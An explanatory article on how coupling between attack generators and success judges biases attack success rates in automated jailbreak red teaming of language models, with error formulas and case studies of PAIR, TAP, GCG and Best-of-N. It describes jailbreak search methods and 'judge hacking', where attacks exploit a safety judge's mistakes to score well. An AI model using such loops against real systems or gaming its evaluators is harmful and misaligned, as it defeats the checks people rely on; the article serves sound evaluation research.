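# Circularity in automated red teaming when attack prompts and their success judges are designed together

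## How does automated red teaming work, and where does circularity enter?

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a malicious attacker does. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, this mostly involves writing prompts to elicit behaviour the developer wanted to prevent, such as giving dangerous instructions or revealing other people's private data. In automated red teaming, software does this work. An attacker (a model or an algorithm) writes the prompts, the target (the model or product under test) answers them, and a judge decides whether each answer counts as a successful attack. The result is usually reported as an attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful goals for which the judge counts the attack as successful.

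Researchers and developers use attack success rates (ASRs) to rank models by safety, to check whether a new safeguard helped, and to argue that one attack beats another. These uses depend on the judge being reasonably independent of the attack, but often it isn't. The judge's scores may have guided the attacker toward the answers that the judge then counts as successes. The attacker and judge may be the same model, or the same team may have built the attack and defined success. The circularity problem is that the reported ASR then partly reflects the connection between attack and judge.

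### One goal, from first prompt to final count

Suppose a bakery has told its customer chatbot to keep the recipe for its ginger biscuits secret, and a tester wants to know whether an attacker can extract it. The attacker, which knows the goal, writes a first prompt. The chatbot declines, and the judge scores the answer 1 out of 10. The attacker receives the prompt, answer and score, then writes a second prompt. This time the chatbot reveals that the biscuits contain black treacle, and the judge gives a 4. On the third attempt, the chatbot writes out a full recipe. The judge gives a 10, the loop stops, and the tester records a success. If the tester tries this with fifty such secrets and thirty end with a 10, the attack success rate (ASR) is 60%.

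Now suppose the chatbot made up an ordinary ginger biscuit recipe, quite different from the bakery's own. The judge has never seen the real recipe, so it gave the detailed, confident answer a 10. The attack failed but counts as a success in the ASR. The mistaken score also ended the search. If the judge had given a 3, the attacker would have kept trying and might have found the real recipe.

In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) built PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), one of the early loops of this kind. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safety training. PAIR's attacker was Vicuna-13B, a small open model, and its judge was GPT-4, which scored each answer from 1 to 10, with only a 10 counting as success. For each of 50 harmful goals, PAIR ran up to 20 conversations of at most three attempts each and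 stopped at the first 10. With GPT-4 as the target, Chao and colleagues reported success on 62% of the goals.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) builds on PAIR with TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which gives the judge more control over the search. TAP's attacker writes several variants at each step. The judge discards those that have strayed from the goal before they reach the target, scores the target's answers to the rest, and keeps the ten highest-scoring attempts for the next round. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research framework in which each verdict updates a memory that helps choose which category of risk to test next. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a loop that uses the scores to train the attacker, changing its weights from round to round.

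In all of these, a judge's error affects the rest of the attack as well as one entry in the final count. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which presents an attack that plans over long conversations, explains that a wrong verdict partway through redirects the later turns, so the same attacker can produce different conversations under a noisier judge.

### Who or what does the judging

In the biscuit case, the baker could settle the matter at once because he knows the recipe. Testers moved away from human judges mainly because of volume. At PAIR's settings, fifty goals can produce 3,000 answers for each target, and the attacker needs each score before it can write its next prompt. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark that ran 18 attack methods against 33 models, say that manual red teaming scales poorly and can't cover the range of situations a model might encounter. Chao and colleagues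 add that it exposes human annotators to a lot of toxic text.

The simplest automatic judge checks an answer against a list of common refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if none appear. This takes little compute but is very crude, since an irrelevant answer about gardening would also count as a success. When Mazeika and colleagues tested various judges on random harmless paragraphs, phrase matching was right only 28% of the time.

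A trained classifier is a model fine-tuned on labelled examples to output "success" or "failure". HarmBench's main judge is a classifier fine-tuned from Llama 2 13B. A prompted language model is a general-purpose model that receives the answer and a rubric (written criteria) and returns a score or verdict, as GPT-4 does in PAIR. Some goals need neither. For copyrighted text, HarmBench compares the output with stored fingerprints of the original, and *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* uses a simple structural check in its loop to detect whether a target refused.

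Mazeika and colleagues compared three judges with human labels on 600 answers. Word matching agreed with the human label about 70% of the time, PAIR's GPT-4 judge 88%, and the team's own classifier 93%. The 93% is probably a little high, because the classifier learned from GPT-4's verdicts, and the team had tuned GPT-4's instructions to do well on those same 600 answers.

The kind of judge can change the measured success rate, and this is clearest when there is no clever attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports success rates for repeating the same unchanged requests many times. The rate was 100% under word matching, 50% under a prompted judge built on the model Qwen3, and 42% under the authors' own informal reading of the answers.

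### J₀, J and s

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the judge used to develop an attack from the judge used to evaluate it. It describes an attack method as a process with three inputs: a system L₀ to develop the attack on, a set of prompts D₀, and a judge J₀. The process produces a set of transformations, which are ways of rewriting a harmful request. The tester applies these to the requests in the evaluation, sends the results to the target system L, and has a judge J mark each response R as 1 (success) or 0 (failure). L₀ may differ from L, since testers sometimes develop an attack on one model and try it on another. J₀ may also differ from J. J₀ is the steering judge, whose scores guide the attack, and J is the scoring judge, whose verdicts produce the attack success rate (ASR).

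The criterion s defines real success. Chouldechova and colleagues call it an "oracle" because the tester normally has no direct access to it. If the rule is a company policy, s would be an expert's ruling on whether the response breaks that policy. In the bakery example, s is the baker's comparison of the chatbot's recipe with the one in the drawer.

With these symbols the gap is easy to state. The quantity of interest is the true success rate, α:

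α = probability that s(R) = 1, for a goal drawn from the population the tester cares about

The ASR instead estimates the probability that J(R) = 1. How far this is from the true probability of success depends on how many real successes the judge catches and how many failures it counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues say the purpose of the experiment is to draw conclusions about s, not J. They also point out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because the rate is calculated over goals, not attacks. For example, the bakery attacker failed twice before receiving a score of 10, but the ASR records one success out of one.

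Circularity in the strict sense is the case J₀ = J. The search uses J₀ to find the response R, so R is not a random sample of the target's behavior. If J₀ and J are the same, one function both selects and grades R, so the final verdict adds no information that the search didn't already have. In PAIR, for example, the program returns a prompt as soon as the judge gives a 10, and the reported "jailbreak percentage" is the share of goals that got a 10, with no second evaluation.

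This doesn't make the number wrong. If J agreed with s on every response, J₀ = J would be the best possible arrangement, because the attacker would be pursuing exactly the right goal. Errors arise where J and s differ. A search for high scores from J will find real successes, but also responses that J overrates. If J instead scores a real success too low, the attacker is steered away from a prompt that worked, and the tester may never count that success.

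Somebody also has to choose s, and until a tester has written it down, there is no fact about how accurate J is. HarmBench counts an attempt as successful if the target clearly tries to do the harmful thing, even when the result doesn't work, in order to measure a model's willingness separately from its skill. The made-up biscuit recipe is arguably a success by that standard, but it plainly isn't by the baker's.

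### HarmBench's warning about PAIR and TAP

Mazeika and colleagues described the strict case in February 2024, within months of the PAIR and TAP attacks. Citing both papers, they wrote that several earlier works use the same classifier inside the attack method and for evaluation. They warned that this "can lead to overfitting on the test metric" and to "substantial gaming". Overfitting here means getting better at satisfying one scorer in ways that don't carry over to anything else. HarmBench therefore supplies one classifier for use during the search and a different one for the final score.

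The warning was based on how the methods were designed, and it included no estimate of how much PAIR or TAP had actually gained. Mehrotra and colleagues, who developed TAP, had also labelled the answers by hand, without seeing which attack method produced them, and found results "qualitatively similar" to GPT-4's. That counts against the idea that GPT-4 scored TAP more leniently than other methods. It is weaker evidence about the absolute figures, because the researchers did the labelling themselves and hiding the method's name doesn't correct for labelling that is too lenient towards every method.

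Some systems still use the same judges to guide attacks and decide whether they succeeded, despite the earlier warning about this design. *AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) replaces the single judge with a jury of models from different families, which debate before they vote, but it also sends the jury's scores and checklist feedback to the attacker during the conversation. The paper compares this to PAIR and TAP and leaves separating the two jobs to future work. It also notes that a real-world attacker would not ordinarily have such feedback. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) does separate the jobs, using a fast scorer to guide the search and a panel of five other models to decide what to report.

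### Three forms of coupling

J₀ = J is one case of coupling, which is any link between how attacks are generated and how they are scored. Coupling takes three forms.

**Shared signal.** The attacker receives feedback from the judge that produces the reported figure. PAIR is the standard example.

Circularity can enter through **shared lineage or training data** when the attacker and judge are the same model, related models, or models trained on the same material. In *AgentRedBench* (2026), a test of AI agents connected to business software, Claude Haiku served as both attacker and judge. Even if no scores passed between the two roles, the same training may have influenced both which attacks Haiku generated and which it scored as successful. To check for this, *AgentRedBench* had GPT-5.4 re-score 178 stored attempts.

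Circularity can also arise when two judges are linked. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss an attack by Huang and colleagues that samples 392 responses to each request and uses an "attacker scorer" to choose the best one to submit to the judge. The scorer and the judge are nominally different (J₀ ≠ J), but Huang and colleagues trained them in the same way, on different data from the same distribution. When Chouldechova and colleagues ran a similar experiment, using the scorer to select responses gave an ASR only modestly below that from using the judge itself to select responses. This shows that the scorer is a close stand-in for the judge, but not whether they share mistakes, since two accurate models could produce the same result as two with the same blind spots.

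Circularity can enter when the same people design an attack and decide how to score it. In 2023, Zou and colleagues introduced an attack called GCG, a set of harmful requests called AdvBench to test it on, and a word-matching check to score the answers. GCG searches for text that makes the target model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The check looks for refusals, which answers that begin by agreeing tend not to contain. The attack's objective is therefore very close to its score, even though no judge guides the search.

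Researchers who invent an attack often also design the evaluation used to test it. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups across ten earlier papers, many of them built by the attack's inventors. *MT-JailBench* (2026) finds the same practice in research on multi-turn attacks, where each method uses its own judge. It also finds that some of the self-reported success rates fall when three judges have to agree.

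Each form can occur without the others. Zhang and colleagues ran CART with every pairing of seven models as attacker and judge, for 49 runs in all. The judge guides the search in all of them, but the same model plays both roles in only seven, so the lineage varies while the shared signal remains. *ADVERSA* (2026) removes the shared signal, because its attacker sees the target's answers but never a score. Its software flags rounds in which the judge and target are the same model. This overlap, in which a model marks its own answers, is related to shared lineage.

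PAIR combines nearly all of these forms of circularity. GPT-4 both guided the search and scored it, so when GPT-4 was also the target, it graded its own responses. Chao and colleagues chose the 50 goals from AdvBench, wrote the judge's instructions and set the success threshold at 10. The attacker, Vicuna, was also linked to GPT-4, because its developers had fine-tuned the original version on conversations from closed models such as GPT-4. If the 62% is wrong, we can't tell from the figure alone which of these links changed it, or in which direction.

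## How do a judge's errors change a measured success rate?

A judge's reliability has two measures. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it labels as successes.

### The error formula

Suppose an attack gets one try at each of 100 goals and really succeeds on 30 of them, so α = 0.3. The judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1. It counts 27 of the 30 real successes and 7 of the 70 failures, and the tester reports an ASR of 34%. The same sum works for any judge and any target:

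expected ASR = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

The value is called "expected" because a single run will vary around it by chance. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this equation the classical misclassification relationship. Rogan and Gladen solved it for the true rate in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses their solution to correct the verdicts of model judges.

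As α goes from 0 to 1, the expected ASR rises in a straight line from FPR to TPR. With the judge above, the expected ASR is 10% for a target on which every attack fails and 90% for one on which every attack succeeds. The judge's errors therefore shrink the expected gap between any two targets, multiplying it by TPR − FPR, which is 0.8 here.

For safe targets, most of the reported successes can be false. If α is 0.02, this judge counts on average 1.8 real successes and 9.8 false ones per 100 goals. Its precision, the share of its "success" verdicts that are correct, is then about 16%, compared with 79% when α was 0.3, even though its error rates are the same in both cases.

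### Two equally vulnerable targets

So far the judge has had the same error rates on every target, but Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the rates differ. Attacks really succeed on half the goals against both target A and target B, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The expected ASR is still 46% for A and 60% for B.

The error rates follow from those figures. With α = 0.5, an accuracy of 0.8 means that TPR − FPR = 0.6, and the ASR is half of TPR + FPR. Solving for each target gives these counts per 100 goals:

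| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Real successes counted (of 50) | 38 | 45 |
| Failures counted as successes (of 50) | 8 | 15 |
| Correct verdicts (of 100) | 80 | 80 |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

The judge mostly misses real successes on A and mostly counts failed attacks as successes on B. Overall accuracy combines both kinds of error, so it can't show this difference. A reader who saw only the attack success rates would conclude that B is less safe.

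Real judges make different errors on different targets. Chouldechova and colleagues cite Claude 2.1, whose distinctive safe responses often led both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge to report harm. Such mistakes were rare with other models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a similar problem when a judge marked exam questions. Two models had almost the same true accuracy in mathematics, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put the slightly better one 4.6 percentage points behind.

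Judge errors can also distort comparisons between attacks. Suppose attack 1 truly succeeds on 40% of goals and attack 2 on 30%, and the judge's TPR is 0.9 for both. Attack 2 adds strings of gibberish to its prompts, which leads to confused answers that the judge often counts as successes, so the FPR is 0.25 for attack 2 and only 0.05 for attack 1. The expected measured ASRs are 39% for attack 1 and 44.5% for attack 2, which reverses the true order. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that prompts of this kind may produce more of the hallucinated answers that common judges wrongly count as successes.

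### How repeated attempts magnify a small error

Most automated attacks make many attempts at each goal, and a goal counts as achieved if the judge labels any one attempt a success. Suppose a target never complies, and the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of its responses. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it makes none in 100 responses is 0.995^100, or about 0.61. With 100 attempts per goal, the tester would therefore report success on about 39% of goals, although no attack worked.

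If a judge wrongly flags each safe response with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K tries is 1 − (1 − f)^K. When f is small, this chance depends almost entirely on f times K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* calculates that a 1% false positive rate over 50 tries gives 39%. PAIR allows up to 60 tries per goal, which would give 26% at a false positive rate of 0.5%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how much judge errors inflate the attack success rates of several attacks, including a sampling attack that made up to 10,000 tries per goal. With 10,000 tries and a judge that wrongly flags one response in 10,000, the measured success rate against a perfectly safe target would be 63%.

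If the target sometimes gives in, false positives can also make the attacker lose real successes, as in the bakery example. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives a formula for a system that generates many answers and submits one that an imperfect checker accepts. The chance that the system submits a correct answer is the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer, multiplied by the checker's precision.

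The same formula applies to an attack that stops at the first response the judge accepts. Suppose each response has a 1% chance of being a real success, the judge's TPR is 0.9, its FPR is 0.5%, and the attacker gets 100 tries per goal. The judge accepts a response on 75% of goals, but the accepted response is a real success on only 49% of goals. With a perfect judge, the attacker would succeed on 63%. The judge's errors therefore inflate the ASR and weaken the attack. With unlimited tries, the reported rate would approach 100%, while the real rate would level off at 65%, the judge's precision.

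A success that comes after many failed attempts deserves more suspicion than an early one. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that when a model repeatedly fails a mathematics problem and then produces an answer that passes, that answer is more likely to be a false positive. The failures suggest that real successes are rare on this problem, while the checker still passes wrong answers at its usual rate. With the judge above, a "success" verdict is right 95% of the time on a goal where one response in ten really succeeds, but only 15% of the time where one in a thousand does.

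Repeated sampling can, however, make a measured success rate less sensitive to a judge's false positives. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), two people checked 400 responses that a judge had marked as harmful. After a correction for false positives, repeated sampling still did much better than a single try, and the errors often affected it less than they affected the single try. Most runs with repeated sampling contained several harmful responses, so one false positive didn't change the result. This requires that real successes are common and that the tester keeps collecting responses after the first "success" verdict.

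### What changes without independence

The 39% figure assumes that every response has the same 0.5% risk of a false positive, regardless of the goal or the results of earlier tries. In practice, errors tend to cluster. Suppose all the false positives fall on 5 of 100 goals, where the judge wrongly flags 10% of responses. The average is still 0.5%, but after 100 tries only those 5 goals will have a false success, so the ASR is 5%. For a given average, such clustering always lowers the ASR. Even without clustering, 100 tries at 0.5% produce an average of half a false positive per goal, so at most 50% of goals could have one.

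Differences in difficulty between goals affect real successes in the same way. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems in a mathematics test 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten tries. The solve rates measured for each problem give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for these differences in jailbreak tests by giving each goal its own unknown success probability.

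There is less direct evidence on how false positives cluster. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's marking of difficult exam answers with the verdicts on which two stronger models agreed. GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers, or 0.05%, which would inflate the score by at most 4.9 percentage points over 100 independent tries. Because this estimate rests on a single false positive, the real rate could be as high as 0.26%, which would raise the maximum inflation to 23 points. The paper also reports that 95.7% of the marking errors fell on 3 of the 20 questions, and gives this as a reason to expect less inflation. But 22 of the 23 errors were correct answers that GPT-4o-mini had rejected, so they provide little evidence about whether its false positives cluster.

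Independence can also fail in the opposite direction. An attacker that sees the scores can stay close to whatever scored well last time, including a response that scored well by mistake. The error rate then rises above 0.5% during the search, so the 39% and 50% limits, which were both calculated from that rate, no longer hold.

### Why coupling undermines a judge's validation

A judge's TPR and FPR are averages over a particular set of responses, so both can change when the responses change. Diagnostic tests in medicine have the same problem. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes an exercise test for coronary artery disease whose ratio of TPR to FPR was 17.0 in patients with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in patients with higher blood pressure. A test's accuracy also depends on the severity of the disease, according to *Sensitivity is not an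 intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*. For a judge, the equivalent of a mild case might be a response that gives only half of the harmful instructions.

Coupling is worse than an ordinary change in the responses being judged, because the attack selects or produces responses according to how this particular judge scores them. Repeated attempts are the simplest example. A tester who validated the judge on randomly chosen responses would correctly find a false positive rate of 0.5%. But if the tester then runs an attack that searches through 100 responses per goal and keeps any that the judge accepts, the same judge has a false positive rate of 39% per goal. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* therefore recommends validating the whole procedure, including the selection of responses.

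*A Coin Flip for Safety* collected human labels for 6,642 responses to attacks on four open models, then tested four judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. HarmBench's classifier had agreed with human labels 93% of the time in its own validation, but it was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to direct requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's.

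To save on labelling, the authors kept only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had marked as harmful. StrongREJECT had therefore already misjudged every harmless response in the set. This makes the test much harder than ordinary judging, so these figures can't show that judges are no better than chance in general. The test is quite close, though, to using one judge to score the results of a search guided by a different judge.

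### Which way each link pushes the figure

Rearranging the error formula gives the bias directly:

expected ASR − α = FPR·(1 − α) − (1 − TPR)·α

The measured attack success rate (ASR) rises when the judge counts failed attacks as successes and falls when it misses real successes. A link between two of the three roles can change the judge's false positive rate (FPR), its true positive rate (TPR) or α.

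If the attacker finds responses that the judge wrongly scores as successes, the judge's false positive rate rises, and so does the measured attack success rate. This effect can be largest on well-defended targets, where most attempts fail and the judge therefore has more failures to miscount.

A blind spot that attacker and judge share lowers the measured ASR. Suppose the bakery's chatbot reveals the recipe's real quantities scattered through a story about the baker's grandmother. The judge gives the story a 2 because it isn't a list of ingredients, so the attacker abandons an approach that worked. An attacker from the same model family as the judge might never ask for a story, even if it received no scores. If 40 of 100 secrets can be extracted, but 15 of them only through stories, the tester will report an ASR of 25% instead of 40%.

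If the attacker did get the story, the response is in the logs and a better judge could find it later, but if the attacker never asked, only a different attacker would reveal the weakness because there is no response to re-score. Inflation and blind spots can also occur in the same run. If the judge missed those 15 secrets and wrongly counted 15 others, the measured ASR would still be correct at 40%, but the tester's list of weaknesses would be wrong.

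A judge may treat text from a related target model differently from comparable text by an unrelated one, a tendency known as self-preference. Whether this raises or lowers the measured success rate depends partly on the rubric. If the rubric rewards specific and convincing answers, a judge that finds the related model's writing more convincing will report more successes. If the rubric scores whether the answer is dangerous, the same favourable impression could lead the judge to report fewer. A judge that is unusually strict with related models would reverse both effects.

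A difference in a judge's accuracy between targets isn't enough to establish self-preference. Fiedler measured TPR − FPR on biology questions. This measure is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. The judge Gemma 4 scored only 0.18 on answers from its relative Gemma 3, compared with 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5. Mistral Large, which belongs to neither family, showed nearly the same gap, with 0.09 and 0.38, so Gemma 3's biology answers were apparently harder to judge.

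**Attacker and target.** This link changes α itself. An attack developed on the target may work much better than one developed on another model and then transferred. If it really succeeds on 60% of goals when developed on the target and on 20% when transferred, a perfect judge will report 60% and 20%. Both figures are correct, but they describe attackers with different access. It would be a mistake to quote the 60% as the risk from an outsider who can't practise on the target, or to rank two targets when the attacker had practised on only one.

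*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* includes a "rewriting" attack in which the target model rephrases the harmful requests itself and also checks whether its own answers are refusals. The final judge scored the attack as successful on 64% of goals for Vicuna-7B, 4% for Qwen3-8B and none for Llama 2-7B. Such figures can be hard to interpret because changing the target also changed the attacker and the judge that steered the attack. Llama 2 may have resisted the attacks well, or it may have been bad at writing them.

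## What happens when an attack searches against the judge that scores it?

A judge can shape an attack through selection or steering, which bias an attack success rate (ASR) differently. In selection, the attacker produces many attempts without seeing any scores, and the judge picks out one that counts as a success. In steering, the attacker uses each score to decide what to try next.

Best-of-N is the usual example of selection. It makes small random changes to the text of a harmful request, collects the target's response to each version, and keeps the response that the judge rates most harmful. The score for one attempt does not affect the next attempt. GCG-REINFORCE is an example of steering because it uses a judge's scores to guide GCG's search, which otherwise does not use a judge. PAIR and TAP also steer, since their attackers receive scores before writing the next prompt.

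Selection gives a judge more chances to make mistakes but doesn't change its error rate. Suppose the judge from the earlier example, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.5%, scores a target that actually complies in 1% of responses. Its precision, the share of accepted responses that are real successes, is 65% whether the attacker draws ten responses or ten thousand. Steering can raise or lower that precision. If the scores lead the attacker to prompts on which the target complies 10% of the time, precision rises to 95%. If they lead to responses that the judge tends to wrongly accept, so that the FPR rises to 5% while the target complies no more often than before, precision falls to 15%. The two cases look alike to the attacker because more attempts score well in both.

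Many attacks use the judge to guide their search and stop at the first response it accepts. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, report that one such attack reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% on all 36 target models. They point out that this figure came from the same judge that scored the candidates, and that the search stopped when the judge accepted one. They say the ASR measures whether the search succeeded within its iteration limit. Because the ASR is 100% for every model, it also can't show which models are safer. Counting the attempts each model withstood might show this, but the judge's errors affect that count too.

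Using a judge to guide an attack also complicates comparisons between attacks. *ATTCK-R* uses GPT-OSS-20B both to guide its attacker and to decide whether the attack succeeded, while X-Teaming, a rival attack in the same comparison, is guided by its own GPT-4o scorer. If GPT-OSS-20B scores both attacks, only ATTCK-R has been guided by the judge that scores it. If each attack is scored by its own judge, the results come from judges that make different errors.

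### Five attacks and 6,642 human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, which appeared in March 2026 and later at ICML, compared five attacks that involve a judge to different degrees and checked the results against human labels. The attacks were repeated direct requests, GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, PAIR and Best-of-N. The study used 100 goals drawn at random from HarmBench's 400 and tested the attacks on four open models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-27B and Qwen-3-32B.

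People rated the responses from 1 (an outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. The authors rated 2,370 responses, and annotators from a labelling service rated the other 4,272. When the authors reviewed 90 of the annotators' assignments, they agreed with the annotators 95% of the time on whether a response was harmful. The raters looked for willingness to comply, so instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful. This criterion is fairly lenient, and a response that fails it has usually refused or dodged the request.

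All 6,642 responses had passed the StrongREJECT filter described earlier, and people agreed with StrongREJECT that 1,437 of them, or 22%, were harmful. The paper swaps the two percentages, giving 78% for harmful and 22% for harmless, and describes the mix as relatively balanced. The counts show that this is a mistake. The paper also reports that ratings became rarer at each step from 1 to 5, so the top three ratings can't make up more than 60% of the total.

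The same detail implies that more than half of the harmless responses received the lowest rating, so most of StrongREJECT's mistakes in this set were not borderline. But the 22% figure combines several attacks and targets, so it isn't StrongREJECT's precision for any single attack or target.

### Near-chance accuracy, and what it applies to

The authors tested the four judges, Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3, on a balanced sample that included 2,746 of these responses. On average, the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip.

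A badly placed threshold can produce a result like this, because a judge might rank responses sensibly but require too high or too low a score before it calls one harmful. To test this, *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful response above a randomly chosen harmless one. At 0.5, the ranking is no better than random, and no threshold will help. For JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B's responses, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack.

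GCG-REINFORCE has the lowest of those values and plain GCG has the highest. The main difference between the two attacks is that GCG-REINFORCE uses a judge to guide its search. JailJudge may have ranked its responses less accurately because the search had favoured responses that judges score wrongly. But the values cover only one judge and one target, and a difference of 0.16 could have other causes.

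Labelling errors can't explain the poor results. If the raters had mislabelled 5% of harmful responses and 5% of harmless ones, a perfect judge would have scored about 90% on the balanced test.

The filter matters more because it makes the test much harder than ordinary judging. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 responses and StrongREJECT flags 100 of them. A second judge is right on only half of those 100, but on 99% of the other 900, most of which are plain refusals. Its overall accuracy is 94%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measured something like accuracy on the flagged responses alone.

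The filter also removed any harmful response that StrongREJECT had missed. The authors mention that a model might look robust because its style of answering leads judges to overlook harm, but they couldn't determine from their data how often this happens.

### Best-of-N before and after correction

In the paper's opening example, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks compared, but the lowest after correction for false positives. This is the sampling attack mentioned earlier, which makes 10,000 attempts per goal and so has many chances to produce a false positive.

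The correction multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision. If an attack has an ASR of 90% but only 20% of the accepted responses are harmful, the corrected rate is 18%. An attack with an ASR of 50% and a precision of 60% has a higher corrected rate of 30%.

Multiplying by precision gives the right answer for an attacker who stops at the first accepted response. An attacker who carries on may do better. Suppose the judge accepts ten responses for every goal, and each has an independent 20% chance of being harmful. The chance that at least one of the ten is harmful is then 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), which describes an attacker trained on a judge's scores, corrects its own rates in this way, and its attacker still beats the untrained version under human labels. With precision p and K accepted responses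 for a goal, the formula is:

chance of at least one real success = 1 − (1 − p)^K

This calculation can overstate the true rate because it treats the ten responses as independent chances, when a judge may misread a particular goal the same way every time. In the extreme case, every accepted response is harmful on 20% of the goals and none is harmful on the rest. Precision and the corrected ASR are then both 20%, however many responses the tester collects. The true rate in this example could be anywhere from 20% to 89%.

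Best-of-N's fall from first place to last is therefore less certain than it looks. The study shows that a single accepted response from Best-of-N is poor evidence of a real success, but it doesn't show how often all the accepted responses for a goal are false, which it would need to do to establish that Best-of-N is the weakest attack.

The authors similarly advise testers to collect several accepted responses per goal instead of stopping at the first. They calculated the probability that at least one of these responses is harmful, and found that Best-of-N needs considerably more of them than other attacks do before a tester can be confident. If the judge's errors are independent, 2 accepted responses are enough for 95% confidence when precision is 80%, and 14 are enough when it's 20%. Someone still has to read the 14 to find which are harmful, and collecting the extra responses doesn't help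 if the judge made the same mistake on all of them.

### Did steering make the responses more harmful?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* sorts its attacks by their risk of "judge hacking", a form of reward hacking in which an attack scores well by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing what the score was meant to measure. The paper puts Best-of-N in an implicit category and GCG-REINFORCE in an explicit one. Direct requests, GCG and PAIR form a third group that supposedly works without feedback from a judge.

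PAIR doesn't belong in that group, because the paper describes its attacker as refining prompts "based on feedback from the victim model and a safety judge". Direct requests aren't a clean baseline either, since repeated sampling gave false positives a chance to build up. Comparing the groups therefore reveals little about steering, and comparing GCG with GCG-REINFORCE is a better test.

The authors also followed several attacks from their early steps to their late ones. Human-rated harm stayed roughly flat, though it should have risen if steering worked as intended. The judges' scores showed no consistent rise, and the responses became no easier to judge. The authors suggest that the attacks may be optimizing for quirks of the judge that have little to do with real harm.

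Their data only partly support this. If an attack learned to exploit a judge, the judge's scores should rise while people's ratings stay flat or fall, but the judge's scores didn't consistently rise.

An appendix gives another explanation. Because of the StrongREJECT filter, in most of the labelled responses the target hadn't simply refused, even at the start of an attack. If an attack turned refusals into answers without making the answers more harmful, the human ratings in this data would stay flat. Suppose the target answers 5 of 100 requests at the first step, and people would call 2 of those answers harmful. By the last step it answers 50, of which 20 are harmful. The share of harmful answers is 40% at both steps, so a chart of human ratings among answered requests would be flat, although the attack now produces ten times as many harmful answers.

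*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* found this pattern when it tracked GCG. Optimisation mainly made refusals rarer, and the harmfulness of the remaining answers hardly changed. It also found that most attacks barely improved their prompts as they ran. Its authors suspected that PAIR owes more of its success to extra attempts than to better prompts. If they are right, PAIR works largely by selecting from many attempts, even though its attacker receives every score.

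A result from Chouldechova and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safer models in an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, and sampled 50 highly random responses to each. Their judge accepted at least one response for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on the same model, under a different judge. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that anyone who proposes a new attack should first show that it beats plain repetition. However, the 83% isn't a human-checked rate, and they note elsewhere that many of the 160 requests were hardly harmful.

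### When the judges agree

If several judges accept a response, it might seem safe to count it as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested this with a measure of agreement that it calls the Judge Concordance score. If p is the share of judges that call a response harmful, the score is:

S = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

H is the entropy of the vote, a standard measure of how evenly it splits. S is 1 when all four judges agree, 0.19 when they split three to one, and 0 when they split evenly. The authors averaged S over the responses to each goal and compared it with the judges' accuracy on that goal. High agreement didn't reliably mean high accuracy, and on several goals the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. Averaging the judges' numerical scores didn't produce a clear match with the human ratings either.

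The judges also tended to be wrong on the same responses. On responses that the other three judges had all misjudged, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%, and another's fell from 59% to 30%. If the judges had made their errors independently, accuracy should have stayed about the same.

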